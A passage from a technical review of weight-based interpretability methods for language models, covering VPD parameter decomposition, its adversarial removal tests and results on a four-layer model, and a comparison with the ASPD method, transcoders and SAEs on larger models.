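But this test doesn't remove the preference for common combinations. The second division of the copying matrix, into French legal text and the perpendicular direction, passes every removal test. It needs one subcomponent on the input $(3, 4)$ and two on French or legal text alone, while the first division needs two on $(3, 4)$ and one on either alone. If every French legal text gives the input $(3, 4)$, the importance loss is lower for the second division once such texts make up more than half of the inputs. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the mix of texts determines which units the method finds.

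In a real model, the weak test can produce very neat explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model that gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts "her" when all the others are absent, and found six. Four carry the femaleness of "princess" forward to the next token, and two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

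The explanation fails when the adversary can choose which of the other subcomponents to keep, and the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. The six-part explanation describes a real route through the model but leaves out most of what determines the prediction, so a weak test made the model look more readable than it is. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much other work that finds small circuits by masking everything else.

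The two searches suggest that the model predicts "his" by default and predicts "her" only when there is specific evidence for it. For "The prince lost", the corresponding four subcomponents were active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with the six subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his".

### Results on a four-layer model

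The model has 67 million parameters and was small enough to decompose almost completely. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile and split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out only the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. About 10,000 subcomponents were alive at the end, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On a typical token, 205 had an importance above zero.

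The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of the decomposition in place. The last column gives the fraction of the original training that the intact model needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
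| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |

Gao and colleagues reported 10% for an SAE that replaced one layer of GPT-4. VPD did slightly better while replacing nearly the whole model, but the two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison is rough.

When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count that included only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders for the same model, the number of active latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, as one would expect from feature splitting.

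A stable count is better evidence of natural units than SAEs offer, because Dorrell's analysis implies that splitting in SAEs has no natural end. But the count could depend on the losses, since stronger penalties on importance or frequency might give a different count that is equally stable.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD damaged the model's predictions less for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or total parameters. However, this comparison gives VPD an advantage, because its training objective includes the model's final predictions and an ordinary transcoder's doesn't. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, though it still held up better when the evaluation objective differed from the training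 objective.

In intruder tests of readability, VPD subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They argue that these small values matter little, because leaving out the weaker subcomponents raises the prediction loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. But that comparison removes all the unimportant subcomponents together, which is the test that VPD is meant to improve on. The texts where a subcomponent matters slightly are also part of what it does, just as an SAE latent's weak activations are.

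The adversary can still do a lot of damage if it searches for long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this by the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 when they are identical. They made the adversary use one set of removals for a whole batch of 128 texts:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
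| 320 | 40.2 |

Removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore ruins the model's predictions. Perfect robustness to such removals may not be the right goal, though. In a network with superposition, every inactive circuit adds a little noise, and these small contributions usually cancel. An adversary can stop them from canceling by removing only the negative ones, even though the model doesn't rely on any of them. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much better robustness is achievable but can't say how much is enough. Until that is clear, a subcomponent with low causal importance is only estimated to be unnecessary.

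### What the subcomponents respond to

The most detailed analysis covers the attention part of the model's second layer. It has six heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens in parallel. In each head, a query matrix reads the current token $x_t$, a key matrix reads an earlier token $x_s$, and the two results give a score for how strongly to attend to it. After VPD has split both matrices, the score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

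$$\text{score}(t, s) = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c^{Q} \cdot x_t)\; k_{c,c'}(t - s)\; (v_{c'}^{K} \cdot x_s) .$$

The factor $k_{c,c'}$ comes from the weights and depends only on the distance between the two tokens. A value matrix and an output matrix then determine what information moves. These are some of the subcomponents that the researchers describe:

| Matrix | Where the subcomponent is active |
|---|---|
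| Query | forms of "to be" and similar verbs |
| Key | the word "it" |
| Key | punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some connecting words |
| Key | the first few tokens of a text |
| Value | conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but" |
| Value | words for times and places, such as "December" and "South" |
| Output | titles and introductions, especially of scientific papers |

The query subcomponent in the first row activates strongly on most copula verbs (verbs like "to be" and "seem"), but it is usually causally important only when the verb comes after "it", "there" or "here". For example, it matters in "there is a problem" but generally not in "she was late". This is because a query affects attention only if some key matches it, and the two keys that match this one respond to "it" and to words such as "there".

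The texts with the strongest signal would suggest the label "copula verbs". Causal importance gives a narrower label, roughly what linguists call existential and expletive constructions. Looking at what the weights do with the signal therefore changed the concept, but the new one also has a name. The detector is also crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The subcomponents that differ most clearly from SAE latents are a pair that direct attention to recent tokens. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. They interact in several heads, most strongly at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect.

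Nobody could label these two subcomponents from the texts that activate them, because almost every token activates them. The researchers worked out their role from the weights and the effects of removing them. Earlier work had identified single heads that attend to the previous token, but the new finding is that one unit produces this behaviour across several heads. No query or key subcomponent they examined was confined to one head, so analysing the model head by head would have split these units wrongly.

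Most of the other subcomponents, such as those for single words, punctuation and position, resemble SAE latents. The dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied also have counterparts among the subcomponents. For example, one subcomponent in the last attention layer is important mainly because it sets the typical size of later activations.

Some subcomponents were harder to describe. One in the early MLP responds to women's names and related words but also to many other contexts, perhaps scientific ones. Another, in a circuit that closes brackets, is active over short stretches of text, apparently where a closing symbol is still to come, but the researchers could not tell which symbol. The automatic labels also did not reflect that two query subcomponents mark the tokens just after the start of a text. All of this evidence comes from a few behaviours with obvious descriptions, such as choosing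 a pronoun or closing a bracket, so we can infer little from it about how common unfamiliar units are in the rest of the model.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested one label by editing the subcomponent it describes. This subcomponent is active on the first character of emoticons, and they changed its output direction to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A conventional method that fine-tunes a small addition to the weights did better when it had 947 examples. With 10 examples, fine-tuning caused fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, but the edit is still good evidence that the label describes what this subcomponent does.

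### Does VPD assume less?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions about a model's representations than dictionary learning does. A transcoder replaces part of the model with a wider network of a different form, which may compute things the original could not. VPD only scales parts of the existing weights up or down, so every version it tests has the model's own architecture. This is an advantage because it rules out some of the shortcuts Olah found in transcoders, and because the same method works on both attention layers and MLPs.

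The claim is weaker for the assumptions that might produce human-readable units. VPD still penalises the number of important subcomponents on each token, and a second penalty favours subcomponents with narrow uses. Each subcomponent reads only one direction, so reading weekdays arranged in a circle would take at least two. Subcomponents can be grouped into larger components afterwards, but the researchers rarely did this because the individual subcomponents were already fairly interpretable. They acknowledge that their measures of simplicity are proxies and may not be the best ones.

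VPD also runs on human text, and the problem of the random lookup table comes back in a new form. Suppose each word has its own vector $e_w$, these vectors have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, and there are as many words as dimensions. Then any matrix at all can be written as

$$W = \sum_w (W e_w)\, e_w^{\top} .$$

Each term is a rank-one subcomponent that responds to exactly one word. On the word "river", only the "river" subcomponent has any effect, so the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output. This decomposition is exact, uses one subcomponent per token and passes every adversarial test. Every subcomponent has a perfect label, even if the numbers in $W$ are random.

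Real models have far more words than dimensions, so the parts would interfere with each other, and activations in later layers also contain context. The example still shows that learning from weights does not by itself remove the bias towards words. Running VPD on a network with random weights would show how much of this bias remains in practice, as the same control did for SAEs.

The evaluation is also familiar, relying on intruder tests judged by a language model and on automatic English labels. VPD's strict removal tests make its units more likely to be features of the model, but they do much less to show that the choice of units is independent of human text or of a preference for sparse, narrow parts.

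### Larger models and activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on larger models and compared it with a method of their own, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD also splits a weight matrix into rank-one parts. It decides which parts are active in a different way, using a sparse encoder that reads the residual stream. The reconstructed output of the matrix is

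$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\, u_c ,$$

where $g_{t,c}$ is 1 if latent $c$ of the encoder is active and 0 otherwise. Training has two main goals. The parts have to reproduce the matrix's output, and the encoder's latents have to reconstruct the residual stream, as in an SAE. ASPD does not require the parts to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination.

In this framework, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. If the encoder reads the matrix's own input along the directions $v_c$, then $v_c \cdot x_t$ both determines whether a part is active and gives its strength. The formula above then becomes a transcoder with encoder directions $v_c$ and decoder directions $u_c$, and the second training goal becomes unnecessary. This holds only under Cao and colleagues' looser definition. A transcoder's parts need not add up to the weights,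 so it would not count as a decomposition in the sense of APD or VPD.

They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, with 2 billion tokens of text and a target of 32 active parts per token. A judge then took the intruder test on 200 parts from each decomposition, where guessing scores 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
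| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The local loss in the last row, which trains VPD to match the output of the matrix as well as the model's final predictions, helped only slightly. Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised plain VPD to 0.53 on GPT-2, about level with the transcoder, but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. With both changes, VPD reached 0.38 and 0.34 on the two larger models, clearly above chance but far below ASPD.

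A failed decomposition is a simpler explanation for the scores near 0.20 than the idea that the weights of larger models consist of units people can't understand. Cao and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of tokens that activate two different parts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Gemma, the average was 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD, so many VPD parts seem to be near-duplicates. Removing VPD parts to change a chosen feature was also no more precise than removing random parts.

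The setup may have contributed to this. VPD's importance network was smaller than in the original work, and Cao and colleagues found that VPD's sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong. Their comparisons cover readability, overlap and editing, but not how well the model predicts text under VPD's masks, so it is hard to tell whether VPD found a valid decomposition that people can't read or failed to find a valid one.

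ASPD's high intruder scores have little to do with weights, because the judge sees only the texts on which a part is active, and the encoder alone determines which texts those are. Assigning every weight part to the wrong latent would leave every score unchanged. The scores therefore show that ASPD has learned readable sparse features of the residual stream, as SAEs already do.

Cao and colleagues have the encoder read the residual stream because the stream contains more varied information than the input to a single matrix. They assume that if a matrix doesn't use a feature, the corresponding part will have small weights. Such a part could get an excellent readability score while doing almost nothing. In their decomposition of all of GPT-2's matrices, the query, key and value matrices in a layer share one encoder, so parts with the same number are active on the same tokens and get the same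 meaning.

Other tests do involve the weights. In one, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output and checked whether removing ASPD parts changed the intended latent more than other latents. On Qwen, removing ASPD parts was 6.7 times as precise as removing random parts, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD. The parts' weights are therefore not arbitrary. But the test measures precision against SAE latents, so it favours methods whose units resemble them.

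They also used ASPD to study how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads involved. In those heads, ASPD found parts for names, for tokens that follow a name and for repeated names. Removing selected pairs of parts from the weights suppressed the expected attention patterns, which is causal evidence for those parts. Since the search followed a known circuit, it was unlikely to find unfamiliar units.

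Activation features can't fully explain the gap between the methods. The transcoder doesn't have to reconstruct the residual stream, yet it scored as well as ASPD on Qwen. But on Gemma it scored only 0.29 against ASPD's 0.62, so residual stream features probably helped a lot there. VPD's subcomponents were also about as readable as transcoder latents in the four-layer model, where VPD had no activation features to start from.

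Another experiment is relevant to whether readability depends on avoiding VPD's strict tests. When Cao and colleagues trained the transcoder to tolerate random removals of its inactive parts, its score fell close to chance on both models, from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen and from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2. The transcoder's readable parts may never have been independent pieces of the computation, and therefore unable to meet the requirement, or the combined objective may simply have been hard to train. The researchers think adapting this loss to their methods is non-trivial but could be valuable.

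The four-layer model is evidence for the second interpretation, because its parts were readable and at least somewhat robust to removal. VPD most likely scored low on the larger models because it failed to decompose them, while ASPD scored high largely because it adds sparse activation features. A more decisive experiment would first get VPD to preserve a larger model's predictions under adversarial removals, and then measure readability. If the readability scores were still near chance, there would be a serious case that the model's weights contain units people have no words for.
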